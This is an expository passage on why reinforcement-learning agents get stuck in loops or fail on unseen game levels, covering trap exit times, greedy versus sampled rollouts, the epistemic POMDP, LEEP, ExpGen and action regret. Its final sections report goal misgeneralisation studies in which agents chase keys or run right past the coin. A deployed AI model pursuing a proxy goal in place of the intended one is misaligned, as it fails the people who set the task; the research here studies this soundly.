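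*PokeRL* (2026) reports how often a reinforcement-learning agent loops while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. It counts a rollout as containing a loop if the agent visits one square too often or repeats a pattern of actions too many times. Of 1,000 rollouts, 41.2% contained a loop, compared with 4.7% after the developers added measures against looping. These percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, so they are not comparable with figures from other studies.

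Rollouts that contain loops often fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as a repeat from the third time an agent takes it in the same state. In 134 household tasks, 44 rollouts contained repeats, and 30 of those failed. In 100 cooking tasks, 51 rollouts contained repeats, and 44 of those failed.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared rollouts with and without loops, where a loop means repeating an earlier request to a software tool and receiving the same answer. Across six language models, 59.5% of the rollouts with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of those without. This does not prove that loops cause failure, because difficult tasks may produce both, and a longer rollout offers more opportunities to repeat a request.

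The loop ratio does not measure skill either. In FrozenLake, a grid game with holes in the ice, *TIDE* reports a loop ratio of 37.7% for a model that solved 61% of the levels and 5.4% for one that solved 12%. An agent can fail without looping, for instance by walking into a hole.

*TIDE* also found that the models' action entropy was lower on steps inside loops than on other steps, meaning that their action probabilities were concentrated on fewer actions. This concentration determines how long an agent that samples its actions stays stuck in a loop.

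### How a small probability decides a long rollout

A *trap* is a small set of states that the policy rarely leaves, though leaving is possible. Let e be the probability that the agent leaves the trap at any given step. It stays for one more step with probability 1 − e. If e is the same at every step, the probability that the agent is still inside after T steps is

(1 − e)^T,

and the average number of steps until it leaves is 1/e.

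Suppose an agent is in a dead end and only one action leads out. One policy gives the useless actions a total probability of 0.98, and another gives them 0.998.

| Chance of leaving at each step | Still inside after 20 steps | After 200 steps | After 500 steps | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67% | 2% | under 0.01% | 50 steps |
| 0.002 | 96% | 67% | 37% | 500 steps |

In a bar chart of action probabilities, a policy that gives the wrong action a probability of 0.98 looks the same as one that gives it 0.998. With a limit of 200 steps, however, the first policy nearly always gets unstuck and the second usually doesn't. It is therefore better to record the small probability of the useful action than the large probability of the wrong one. The logits also show the difference clearly. If there are only two actions, the gap between their logits is 3.9 for the first policy and 6.2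 for the second.

The formula can also be used to estimate e from a rollout. Agent-1 stayed in its corner for all 200 steps. If e were 0.015, it would stay that long in only about 5% of rollouts, so e was probably lower. This estimate is rough because Agent-1's chance of leaving surely varied from square to square, and because Zhang and colleagues selected this rollout as an illustration.

### A trap made of two squares

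Most traps contain more than one state, and the chance of leaving differs between them. Take two neighbouring squares at the end of a corridor. Square A is the dead end, and square B lies between A and the rest of the maze. The policy gives these probabilities:

| Agent is in | Moves to A | Moves to B | Leaves the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (walks into a wall) | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.08 (walks into a wall) | 0.02 |

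Let t_A and t_B be the average number of steps until the agent leaves, starting from A and from B. Every step counts as one, and after it the agent is either in A, in B or outside, so

t_A = 1 + 0.10 t_A + 0.90 t_B,

t_B = 1 + 0.90 t_A + 0.08 t_B.

The solution is t_B = 100 and t_A ≈ 101. The agent has a 0.02 probability of leaving at each step it spends in B, but its average stay is about 100 steps instead of 50 because it spends half its time in A, where it cannot leave.

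The same method works for a trap of any size. Mathematicians call this model an absorbing Markov chain: the agent moves at random between the states of the trap until it reaches a state that it never leaves, which here stands for "outside". Write the probabilities of moving from each trap state to each other trap state in a square table, the matrix Q. The equations above then become t = 1 + Qt, where t lists the average exit times and 1 is a column of ones. Solving for t gives

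t = (I − Q)⁻¹ · 1,

where I is the identity matrix. For the two squares,

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Q, row A | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Q, row B | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| (I − Q)⁻¹, row A | 51.1 | 50 |
| (I − Q)⁻¹, row B | 50 | 50 |

Each entry of (I − Q)⁻¹ is the average number of steps the agent spends in the column's square if it starts in the row's square. The sum of a row is the average exit time from that starting square. An agent that starts in B spends an average of 50 steps in each square, so it walks into a wall about 50 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.08 = 9 times before it gets out. To find the share of agents still inside after T steps, the evaluator raises Q to the power T and adds up the starting square's row. About 13% of agents that start in B are still inside after 200 steps.

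If the chance of leaving B falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and the chance of walking into the wall there rises by the same amount, the exit time from B rises from 100 to 1,000 steps. The policy in A is the same in both cases, and it is correct, because A is a dead end and moving towards B is the only way out. A probe of A alone would therefore reveal nothing wrong, even though the agent's policy in B traps it in both squares.

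To use this on a real agent, the evaluator can take the most frequently visited states from rollouts that ran out of time, read the action probabilities in each, and use the rules of the game to work out where each action leads. The predicted exit time should match how long the agent stays in those states in new rollouts. If it does not, the list of states is probably missing something. For example, a network with memory may act differently on its tenth visit to a square than on its first, and the evaluator would have to treat the two visits as separate states.

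### Choosing the time limit

Zhang and colleagues stopped each rollout after 200 steps, while Kanagawa and Kaneko stopped theirs after 500. The Procgen maze game also allows 500 steps, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022).

A much shorter limit would hide traps. After 20 steps, most agents in a trap are still there whether their chance of leaving is 0.02 or 0.002. They count as timeouts, but so does an agent that is still walking steadily towards a distant key. A short limit also hides how much a stuck agent loses. Agent-1 had lost only 0.04 to wall penalties by step 16, compared with 0.48 by the end.

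*Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes a related problem in training, where agents repeatedly chose the same invalid move. Resetting the game after a set number of steps broke most of these loops and improved learning. But the resets also kept the penalties from building up, so the learning curves were hard to compare with those of agents trained without resets.

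A reasonable starting point for the step limit is a multiple of the shortest possible solution. If the longest level takes a planner 40 steps, a limit of 200 gives the agent five times as long as it needs. The evaluator can then plot the share of rollouts solved by each step. *TIDE* sets its limits where such curves level off, which is at 30 steps in FrozenLake.

That is sensible for comparing how quickly agents solve tasks, but it can miss a slow escape from a trap. With e = 0.002, about 0.13% of the originally trapped agents get out at each step around step 200. The curve looks almost flat, although two thirds of the agents are still inside. Some of the unfinished rollouts are therefore worth continuing for much longer, since all but 2% of these agents would have left by step 2,000.

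A long step limit can mislead too if the evaluator reports only the final success rate, because an agent that spends 1,000 steps in a corner before reaching the goal counts the same as one that goes straight there. *TIDE* also reports the area under the curve, which is larger when the agent solves tasks sooner. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of a set of household tasks, but their areas were 59.0 and 62.9 out of 100.

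### Greedy and sampled rollouts of the same network

An agent in the two-square trap gets out after about 100 steps on average if it samples its actions. If the same network acts greedily, it moves back and forth between A and B forever. Running the network both ways on the same levels is therefore a simple test for traps.

Checking a greedy rollout also takes little compute. If the game has no randomness and the network has no memory, the agent does the same thing each time it returns to a state. Everything after the first exact repeat is therefore the same cycle, and the evaluator can stop there. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) saw the simplest form of this cycle in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, where an agent that had to name the object in a picture repeated its wrong guess at every step.

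Keshari ran this comparison in eight Procgen games, with six networks per game. The table gives results for four of the games after the shorter of the two training runs.

| Average return on held-out levels | Sampled actions | Greedy actions | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

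In Heist, the greedy agents solved only about 5% of the new levels, far fewer than the random player. Keshari suggests that greedy agents may repeat a failing route where random play would eventually reach the goal, but did not count these repeats to confirm it.

Procgen's duplicate actions are another possible explanation, because they can mislead a greedy agent. If three actions that all move left have probabilities of 0.2 each and "up" has 0.3, the greedy agent goes up, although the policy favours left by two to one. Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. In Miner, this changed the direction of play on 38% of steps, but the agents still scored below the random player, as they did in Heist. Duplicate actions therefore do not seem to be the main cause, though the test could not account for actions that are equivalent only in some states.

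Sampling does not always help. In FruitBot, the robot has to steer through gaps in walls, and an occasional random action probably does more harm than good. A difference between greedy and sampled rollouts, in either direction, shows only that the less likely actions matter. To attribute the difference to traps, the evaluator also needs to see higher loop ratios and more timeouts in the greedy rollouts.

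Getting stuck does not prove that an agent has memorised its training levels. Keshari's figures imply that in Miner the same networks averaged about 7.5 on their training levels with sampled actions and only 1.2 with greedy ones. Greedy play failed even on familiar levels, so most of the difference between sampled and greedy play must come from something other than the level being new. The comparison is informative about memorisation when greedy rollouts succeed on training levels but get stuck on held-out ones.

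Sampling changes every decision, including those that were right, so it does not isolate the effect of loops. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), a study of planning problems, makes this point and instead runs the greedy policy twice, once unchanged and once with a rule against revisiting states, stopping after 1,000 steps. If the agent succeeds only with the rule, its preferences were good enough to reach the goal, but a cycle stopped it. If it fails both times, it may be heading in the wrong direction, or the rule may have left it with no unvisited state to go to.

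Published scores seldom reveal greedy traps of this kind. Keshari examined the code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them tested policy-gradient agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the agents' actions. In nine of the eleven, the test code contained no explicit choice between sampled and greedy actions.

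## Why does an agent with few training environments get stuck in new ones?

A greedy agent without memory takes the same action every time it returns to a state, so one wrong choice can trap it in an endless loop. Ghosh and colleagues argue that ordinary training leads towards this kind of policy because it works well in environments the agent knows. It fails in new environments, where the agent may need to try a different action after its first choice goes wrong.

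### Why training favours a fixed choice

Suppose an agent at a junction can expect a return of 0.9 if it goes left and 0.5 if it goes right. If it goes left 80% of the time, it averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is less than the 0.9 it would get by always going left. No mixture of actions can beat the best single action, because the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its actions. Memory doesn't help either, as long as the current observation contains everything that affects what happens next. Such an environment is a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP), and it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless.

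When an agent trains on 200 mazes with visible walls and goals, its policy can assign one correct action to every state of every maze, and training raises the probabilities of those actions. An entropy bonus keeps these probabilities somewhat below 1, so real agents' policies are usually not fully deterministic. An agent that samples its actions will therefore leave a trap eventually, but the average exit time may be far longer than the time limit.

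Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works in 95% of zoos, or follow a hand-drawn map at the entrance. After enough practice in a few zoos, the robot reads their maps without error, so training favours the map. But if it reads the map correctly in only 80% of new zoos, looking through the windows is the better strategy there, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

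### The epistemic POMDP

The picture of a new maze shows the whole maze, so a planning program could work out the route from it. But the 200 training mazes don't determine the general rule for getting from a picture to a route, because many different rules fit all of them. Ghosh and colleagues treat the right rule as a hidden part of the environment.

Let D be everything an agent can learn from the training levels, and let W be one complete description of how the environment works, including in levels outside the training set. Many descriptions agree with D but differ about other levels. Given a prior belief about which descriptions are plausible, Bayes' rule assigns each one a probability P(W|D).

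Now imagine a game in which chance picks one W according to these probabilities at the start of each rollout. That W then holds until the end. The full state is the pair (W, s), but the agent observes only s. A problem in which the agent sees only part of the state is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the *epistemic POMDP*, because its hidden part represents the agent's epistemic uncertainty. The average return of a policy in this game is

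J_ep(π) = Σ_W P(W|D) · J(π, W),

where J(π, W) is the policy's average return if W is the true description. If the prior is right, J_ep(π) equals the return that one should expect in the test. The best policy for the imagined game is therefore also the best policy for new levels.

This policy generally needs memory. If the agent goes left and meets a dead end, it must remember this to rule out every description in which left was correct. The best policy without memory generally acts randomly in some states, because it has no other way to avoid repeating a mistake.

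The best action may even be one that isn't best under any single description. Suppose two descriptions are equally likely. Action A earns 1 under the first and loses 2 under the second, action B does the reverse, and waiting earns 0. An agent that knew which description was correct would never wait, but one that doesn't know and has no memory should always wait, because A and B each lose 0.5 on average. Training that maximises reward under either description alone would not teach the agent to wait.

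The hidden description does not matter when one policy is optimal under every description that fits the training levels, and ordinary training can find that policy. More levels help partly because they rule out descriptions under which different behaviour would be optimal.

### Guessing what is in a picture

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. In each rollout, the agent receives one picture and guesses its label repeatedly. The rollout ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1.

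In one experiment, a DQN agent, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, was trained to label 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. A lack of exploration during training can't explain this, because the agent's store of experience already contained every possible guess for every training picture before training began.

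The researchers compared the DQN agent with two variants. One made the same first guess as the DQN agent and, if that was wrong, chose at random among the ten labels from then on. The other used a separate classifier with the same network design and tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

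The random variant always makes the same first guess as the DQN agent, so the two recognise pictures equally well and their scores differ only because of what they do after a mistake. When the first guess is wrong, the DQN agent loses 20 points, the random variant loses about 8.8 on average, and an agent that guesses by elimination never loses more than 9.

### The square-root rule

How should an agent without memory guess? Let p(a) be the probability that label a is correct, given what the agent could learn from the training pictures, and let π(a) be the probability that the agent guesses it. If a is correct, the agent needs 1/π(a) guesses on average. Over all the labels, the average is

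G = Σ_a p(a)/π(a).

To find the lowest G, consider moving a little probability from one label to another. A small increase in π(a) reduces G at the rate p(a)/π(a)². At the minimum this rate must be the same for every label, since otherwise the agent could still gain by moving probability. So π(a)² is proportional to p(a), which gives

π(a) = √p(a) / Σ_b √p(b).

With these probabilities, the average number of guesses is (Σ_a √p(a))².

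Suppose a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. The agent should guess "shirt" with probability 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and "coat" with probability 0.43.

| Rule | Chance of guessing "shirt" | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more likely label | 1 | 1 in 64% of cases, but no end in the other 36% |
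| Both labels equally often | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| In proportion to p | 0.64 | 2.00 |
| Square-root rule | 0.57 | 1.96 |
| Elimination, which needs memory | 1 at first, then 0 | 1.36 |

The square-root rule spreads its guesses more evenly than p does, because the agent takes a long time to guess a label it rarely tries, even when that label is correct. In this example, the rule is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and memory makes a much larger difference.

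The rule also assumes that the agent can keep guessing until it is right. If only the first guess counted, as in ordinary image classification, the agent should always choose the most likely label. A short time limit has a similar effect. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.91, nine others have 0.01 each, and the agent gets at most 20 guesses. An agent that always picks the most likely label makes 1.8 wrong guesses on average, while one that follows the square-root rule makes about 1.9. Repeating the same guess is therefore most harmful when the agent is often wrong and has plenty of time to try other labels.

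### Why noise everywhere is not a general cure

Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding some randomness to every action can fail badly, even though a random policy can be better than a fixed one. In their example, an agent follows a branching path and goes left or right at each junction. The goal is at either the far left end or the far right end, with equal probability. An agent that reaches any other end goes back to the start.

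The best policy without memory chooses left or right at random at the first junction and goes the same way at every later one, so it reaches the correct end on half of its attempts. A fully deterministic policy always follows the same path, so it never reaches the goal if the goal is at the other end.

Now suppose the agent takes the wrong turn with probability 0.1 at every later junction. With ten junctions in all, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19 per attempt, so it needs about five attempts on average instead of two. With 50 junctions it needs about 350. The randomness helps at the first junction, where the agent cannot know which way to go, but hurts at all the others.

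An entropy bonus gives the right amount of randomness in one special case. In a guessing game with a single state, a bonus of weight 1 leads to probabilities proportional to exp(r_a), where r_a is the reward for action a. This matches the square-root rule if p(a) is proportional to exp(2r_a). For the shirt and the coat, the two rewards would have to differ by about 0.29. Ordinary training doesn't adjust rewards this way, and it applies the same bonus in familiar and unfamiliar states.

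Keshari's comparison of greedy and sampled actions also gave mixed results. Sampling helped in Miner but not in FruitBot. In BossFight, a shooting game, the greedy agents did better in five of six networks, with an average of 2.28 against 1.36.

### Fifty mazes and a linked ensemble

Ghosh and colleagues also trained agents on only 50 levels of the Procgen maze game. An ordinary PPO agent's return on new mazes fell during training, until the agent did worse than the random policy it had started from. We would expect this if training replaced aimless wandering, which sometimes reaches the goal, with fixed choices that are often wrong. But the researchers measured returns and did not count loops, so some of these agents may have failed in other ways.

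Their remedy, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains four policies together. For each policy, it draws levels at random from the training set with replacement, which produces four different but overlapping sets. The four sets stand in for different possible descriptions of the environment. When the agent acts, LEEP takes the highest probability that any policy gives to each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

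π(a|s) = max_i π_i(a|s) / Σ_b max_i π_i(b|s).

Suppose three policies give "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while the fourth gives the reverse. The highest probability any policy gives is 0.9 for both actions, so the combined agent goes each way half the time. An average would have given "left" 0.7. If all four policies give "left" 0.9, the combined agent does too. It therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree than where they agree.

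Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one. When a maze is in only one policy's training set, the other three act in it much as they would in a new maze. The penalty therefore pushes the first policy away from behaviour that works only because it was trained on that maze.

*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of LEEP's developers, gives scores for agents trained on 200 levels. The average score in new mazes was 5.11 with PPO and 6.53 with LEEP. In Heist, the averages were 2.84 and 3.73. Four policies trained without the penalty that links them scored 5.78 in the maze, so most of the improvement there came from the linking. Eight linked policies scored 6.91, but they also had more training in total.

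LEEP does not work in every game. When Zisselman and colleagues tested it in Miner, it scored 1.1 on new levels, while PPO scored 7.8. It also scored only 1.9 on the training levels, where PPO scored 11.3, so it had largely failed to learn the game.

### Memory alone does not free the agent

An agent needs memory to work by elimination, but it may not learn to do so even with memory. Rahme added a second network to a PPO agent. This network read the rollout so far, learned to identify the training level, and passed its summary to the policy. It identified the level with more than 99% accuracy, yet the agent scored 5.25 in new mazes, hardly more than ordinary PPO, which scored 5.11. In Heist the two agents scored almost the same. Zisselman and colleagues gave PPO a different kind of memory and got 5.4 in Maze, slightly below the 5.6 they got without it.

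The agent probably gets stuck because training never rewarded it for recovering from mistakes caused by unfamiliarity. It could see the whole of each training maze and had practised in it many times. In the version with hidden walls, agents used their memory, but apparently only to recognise the training mazes.

### Training an agent to explore

Zisselman and colleagues gave the agent a different task. They rewarded it for visiting as many different states as possible, whatever the game's own goal was. At each step, the agent's reward was

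r = ln(distance between the current image and a similar earlier one).

The method first shrinks each image to 21 by 21 pixels to save computation. It then compares the current image with earlier images from the same rollout and bases the reward on the distance to the second most similar one. An agent that goes back and forth between two squares soon sees nearly the same images again and earns little. To do well, it has to keep moving to new parts of the maze.

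Memory was important for exploring. In Maze, an agent with memory collected over 90% of the exploration reward earned by following the right-hand wall. This rule works without knowledge of the particular maze, whereas the quickest route to the cheese differs between mazes. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploring is therefore harder to memorise, but they do not give a full theoretical explanation.

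They measured the generalisation gap as a share of the training score, using 200 training levels.

| Game | Gap when trained for the game's reward | Gap when trained to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because each uses its own reward. An exploring agent earns some reward for covering part of a maze, while an agent trained to find the cheese earns nothing unless it reaches it. The 1.7% gap also seems to be at the favourable end, since the gap in Maze ranged from 7.7% to 19.7% when Zisselman and colleagues varied the settings of the exploration reward. All of these gaps were still well below 38.8%, and exploring agents had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja.

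### Exploring only when the agents disagree

An agent trained only to explore does not solve the maze. It learns to avoid the cheese, because reaching it would end the rollout and stop the exploration reward. Zisselman and colleagues therefore combined the exploring policy with ten PPO agents trained separately on the game's own reward. They called the method ExpGen, short for "Explore to Generalize".

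At each step, all ten agents propose an action. In Maze, ExpGen takes an action if at least six of them propose it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, usually only a few. If it always took one step, it might move the agent to a neighbouring square where the ten agents agreed to go straight back, leaving the agent stuck in a loop.

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best method, and 56% for a single PPO agent. After twice as many training steps, PPO still scored lower than ExpGen (5.78 versus 8.33).

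According to Keshari, the lowest score on Procgen's standard scale comes from an agent trained without seeing the game. That score is 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist. PPO did only a little better in new mazes, scoring 5.6, and did worse in Heist, scoring 2.4. ExpGen scored 8.3 in Maze and 7.4 in Heist.

Exploration is risky where one wrong step is fatal, such as next to the lava in the grid game. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding another ensemble that estimates how bad each action is, so that the agent can avoid dangerous actions while it explores.

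### What the remedies reveal about the cause

The PPO agents had almost certainly learned something useful for new mazes. ExpGen's exploring policy avoids the cheese, so when ExpGen succeeded, the PPO agents must usually have supplied the final moves. They could choose the right moves in some parts of a new maze but could not reliably reach those parts. A single PPO agent failed to solve 44% of new mazes, and ExpGen lowered that failure rate by 27 percentage points. This suggests that much of the failure came from how the agent acted after a wrong or uncertain choice.

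The ensemble that acted at random after a disagreement scored only 6.2, so having ten agents does not by itself explain the improvement. Random steps often cancel each other out, whereas the exploring policy leads the agent to a different part of the maze. The comparison does not prove that the single agents were going round in loops, because some may have been heading steadily in the wrong direction, and exploring would have helped them too.

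In other games the problem seems to have a different cause. The table also includes IDAAC, which trains the network to ignore image features that are irrelevant to the task. This improves what the agent recognises but does not give it a way to explore.

| Average return on new levels | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
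| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

In Maze, IDAAC did no better than PPO, while exploring with ExpGen helped a lot. In BigFish, where a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones, IDAAC helped more than exploration did. Colours and backgrounds change between levels, and an agent that ignores them can use the same skill in every level. In Plunder, a shooting game, ExpGen did worse than PPO. An evaluator can use the same comparison to diagnose an agent's failures. If exploration helps and better recognition does not, getting stuck is probably a large part of the problem.

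### Learning from people who could not see the maze

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested the idea without reinforcement learning. They asked people to play 200 levels each of Maze and Heist and trained networks to imitate them. Some players saw the whole level and could go straight to the goal. Others saw only the area immediately around them and had to search for the goal. The networks received the complete image whichever group they were imitating.

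Both networks came close to the maximum score on the training levels. With further training, the network that had copied the players with a restricted view kept improving on new levels, while the other network's score fell slightly. The two networks had the same design and the same view of the levels, so the difference must come from the behaviour they copied.

Searching took an average of 51.6 steps per maze, compared with 28.6 for players with a full view, so the same number of games produced more training data. To check whether the extra data explained the result, the researchers trained another network on more than twice as many full-view games, matching the total number of steps, and it still overfitted.

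They also proved an upper limit on how much return the imitating network loses on new tasks. One term in this limit grows with

√(I/m),

where m is the number of training tasks and I measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour draws on information about the particular task. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. That is a limit on the loss, though, and the actual loss need not shrink at the same rate. The demonstrator also has to be able to solve the task without the missing information.

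The same team tried the method on a robot arm that had to insert pegs into matching holes. They trained it on a square and a star and tested it on a plus sign and an ellipse. After ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded in 20% of attempts with the plus sign and 17% with the ellipse. When the demonstrators could not see the shape of the hole, those rates were 100% and 96%. The robot also did better on the two training shapes, so part of the benefit was a general ability to correct errors. But hiding too much was harmful. When heavy noise covered their view, the demonstrators themselves often failed, and the robot's success rate with the plus sign fell to 21%.

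### Later work and the best score so far

*Beyond Markovian* (2025) extends the argument to language models that reason step by step. Under the ordinary objective, a policy that has memorised the answers to the training problems can be optimal, and reconsidering an answer earns it no extra reward. The paper proposes training on an explicit range of possible environments instead, so that gathering information during the test is worthwhile. This approach closely resembles the epistemic POMDP.

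Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, tried to create more variety from the same levels by training a world model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each game. Their agents practised only in situations the model generated, and practised more in those where they still had most to learn. They scored 5.41 in new mazes, compared with 4.62 for agents that practised in situations selected at random from the model and 4.32 for the best method without a world model. In Heist they scored 2.91, close to the 3.15 that Keshari measured for a random player, although the test conditions may have differed. Their scores can't be compared fairly with ExpGen's because these agents never practised in the real game.

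In 2023, ExpGen scored 8.3 in new mazes, the highest score that any of these reinforcement-learning studies reports for 200 training levels. An agent with that score fails to solve about one new maze in six. Keshari's measurements from September 2026 do not include Maze.

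## Why does an agent prefer an action that looks good nearby but does badly overall?

An agent can fail in a new level without getting stuck. In the maze game with the diamonds, it might walk straight to the key and end the game with both diamonds still on the map. The key earns 0.1 at once, so the choice looks good if only the next step is considered. But by ending the game, the agent gives up any reward it could still have earned.

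### The cost of a single action

Let V*(s) be the average return that a perfect player would collect from state s onwards. Let Q*(s,a) be the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and a perfect player takes over afterwards. The *action regret* is the difference,

V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

It is zero for the best action and positive for every worse one.

In a constructed example, the agent stands beside the key with both diamonds uncollected and plenty of time left. A perfect player would fetch the diamonds and then return for the key, so V* is 2.1. Stepping onto the key ends the game, so Q* for that action is 0.1 and its regret is 2.0. If the policy gives this step a probability of 0.9 and the best action the remaining 0.1, the expected regret is 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. Even with perfect play from then on, the agent averages only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.30.

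### Adding up the regrets of a rollout

The performance difference lemma extends this from one action to a whole rollout. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also traces it to work by Howard from 1960. If J* is the average return of a perfect player and J(π) that of the agent, then

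J* − J(π) = average over the agent's rollouts of Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

In words, the total return lost equals the sum of the action regrets in the states the agent visits.

The proof starts with a game without randomness, where Q*(s_t, a_t) is the reward r_t plus the value of the next state, V*(s_{t+1}). The regret at step t is therefore V*(s_t) − r_t − V*(s_{t+1}). When we add up all the steps, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. The value after the end of the game is zero, so the sum is V*(s_0) minus the rewards the agent collected, which is the return it lost. With randomness, the same holds on average.

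The sum runs over the states the agent visits, so a bad action in a state it never reaches doesn't lower its return, but a small error in a state it often passes through can lower it a lot. Suppose the agent walks past the key ten times before it has collected a diamond, with a 0.05 probability of stepping onto it each time. The probability that it takes the key is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, so it loses 0.80 on average.

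The same weighting affects training. Kakade and Langford point out that improvements in rarely visited states barely change the average return, even when the agent needs them to play well. In one of their examples, an agent moves between two states and initially spends 20% of its time in the second. As training raises the chance of staying in the first, the share of time in the second falls as low as one in ten million. The agent then learns almost nothing in the second state, and its reward stalls for a long time. An agent like this would show the same local preference in its training levels, so a low return in new levels would not indicate memorisation.

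### Mistakes that the agent could still undo

Action regret assumes perfect play afterwards, so it is large for mistakes that can't be undone, such as taking the key too early or stepping into lava, but it can be zero for a wrong turn. Suppose the cheese in a maze is worth 10 and extra steps carry no penalty. If the agent turns away from the cheese at a junction, a perfect player could still turn round and reach it. Under the lemma, the loss then falls on the later step that leaves too little time to reach the cheese.

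Zhang and colleagues' Agent-1, which never left one corner of a new maze, shows the same pattern. It scored −0.48 instead of 2.1, a loss of 2.58. Wall penalties account for 0.48 of this. The agent collected one diamond, so the remaining 2.1 comes from missing the second diamond (1), not reaching the key (0.1) and running out of time (1). Under the lemma, these losses fall on the steps after which the agent no longer had time to fetch the diamond or reach the key.

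To find out what a wrong turn costs a particular agent, the evaluator can replace the perfect player with the agent's own policy. Let V^π(s) be the agent's average return from state s, and Q^π(s,a) its average return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy as usual. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the lemma in a general form that compares any two policies. Applied here, and leaving out discounting, it becomes

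J* − J(π) = average over a perfect player's rollouts of Σ_t [Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t)].

Suppose the agent reaches the cheese in 95% of rollouts after turning towards it, but in only 5% after turning away. Its expected return is then 9.5 after the first turn and 0.5 after the second, a difference of 9, although the action regret is zero. The evaluator can measure this difference by forcing each turn in a set of rollouts and then letting the agent choose its own actions.

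### How a bad rule can earn full marks in training

The simplest explanation for such choices is that the agent learned a local pattern that predicted reward in every training level. Suppose the key is far from the start in all ten training mazes, so the trained agent reaches it only after collecting both diamonds. The rule "if the key is beside you, take it" then has no regret in any state the agent visits, and training strengthens it. In a new maze with the key next to the start, following the same rule leads to a regret of 2.0.

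This would explain why some of Justesen and colleagues' agents, trained on a single level, scored worse than random play on new levels. It would also fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that a network in their grid rated a step into the lava highest. But neither result shows which pattern misled the agent.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence, although its agents trained on a wide variety of levels. In one game, the agent has to pick up keys to open chests, and only the chests earn reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, with chests still unopened, it spent the rest of the rollout trying to reach the pictures of keys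 in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

An agent may also have learned a habit of direction or position, such as always going right, or it may tend to go to the nearest object that looks like a goal. Langosco and colleagues' other experiments provide strong evidence for habits of direction and position. The evidence that agents go to the nearest such object is more mixed and comes mainly from a later study of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents.

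### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent remains capable but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on.

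The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than if the coin had been invisible. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed it far less often.

In training, the rules "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both lead to the coin. To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 rollouts, and each time it passed through and continued right, which is evidence that it had learned "go right".

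The agent's estimate of its future reward followed a different rule. It was highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it had gone through. Across 950 images from various points in the levels, the estimate did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An evaluator who relied on these estimates would therefore have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

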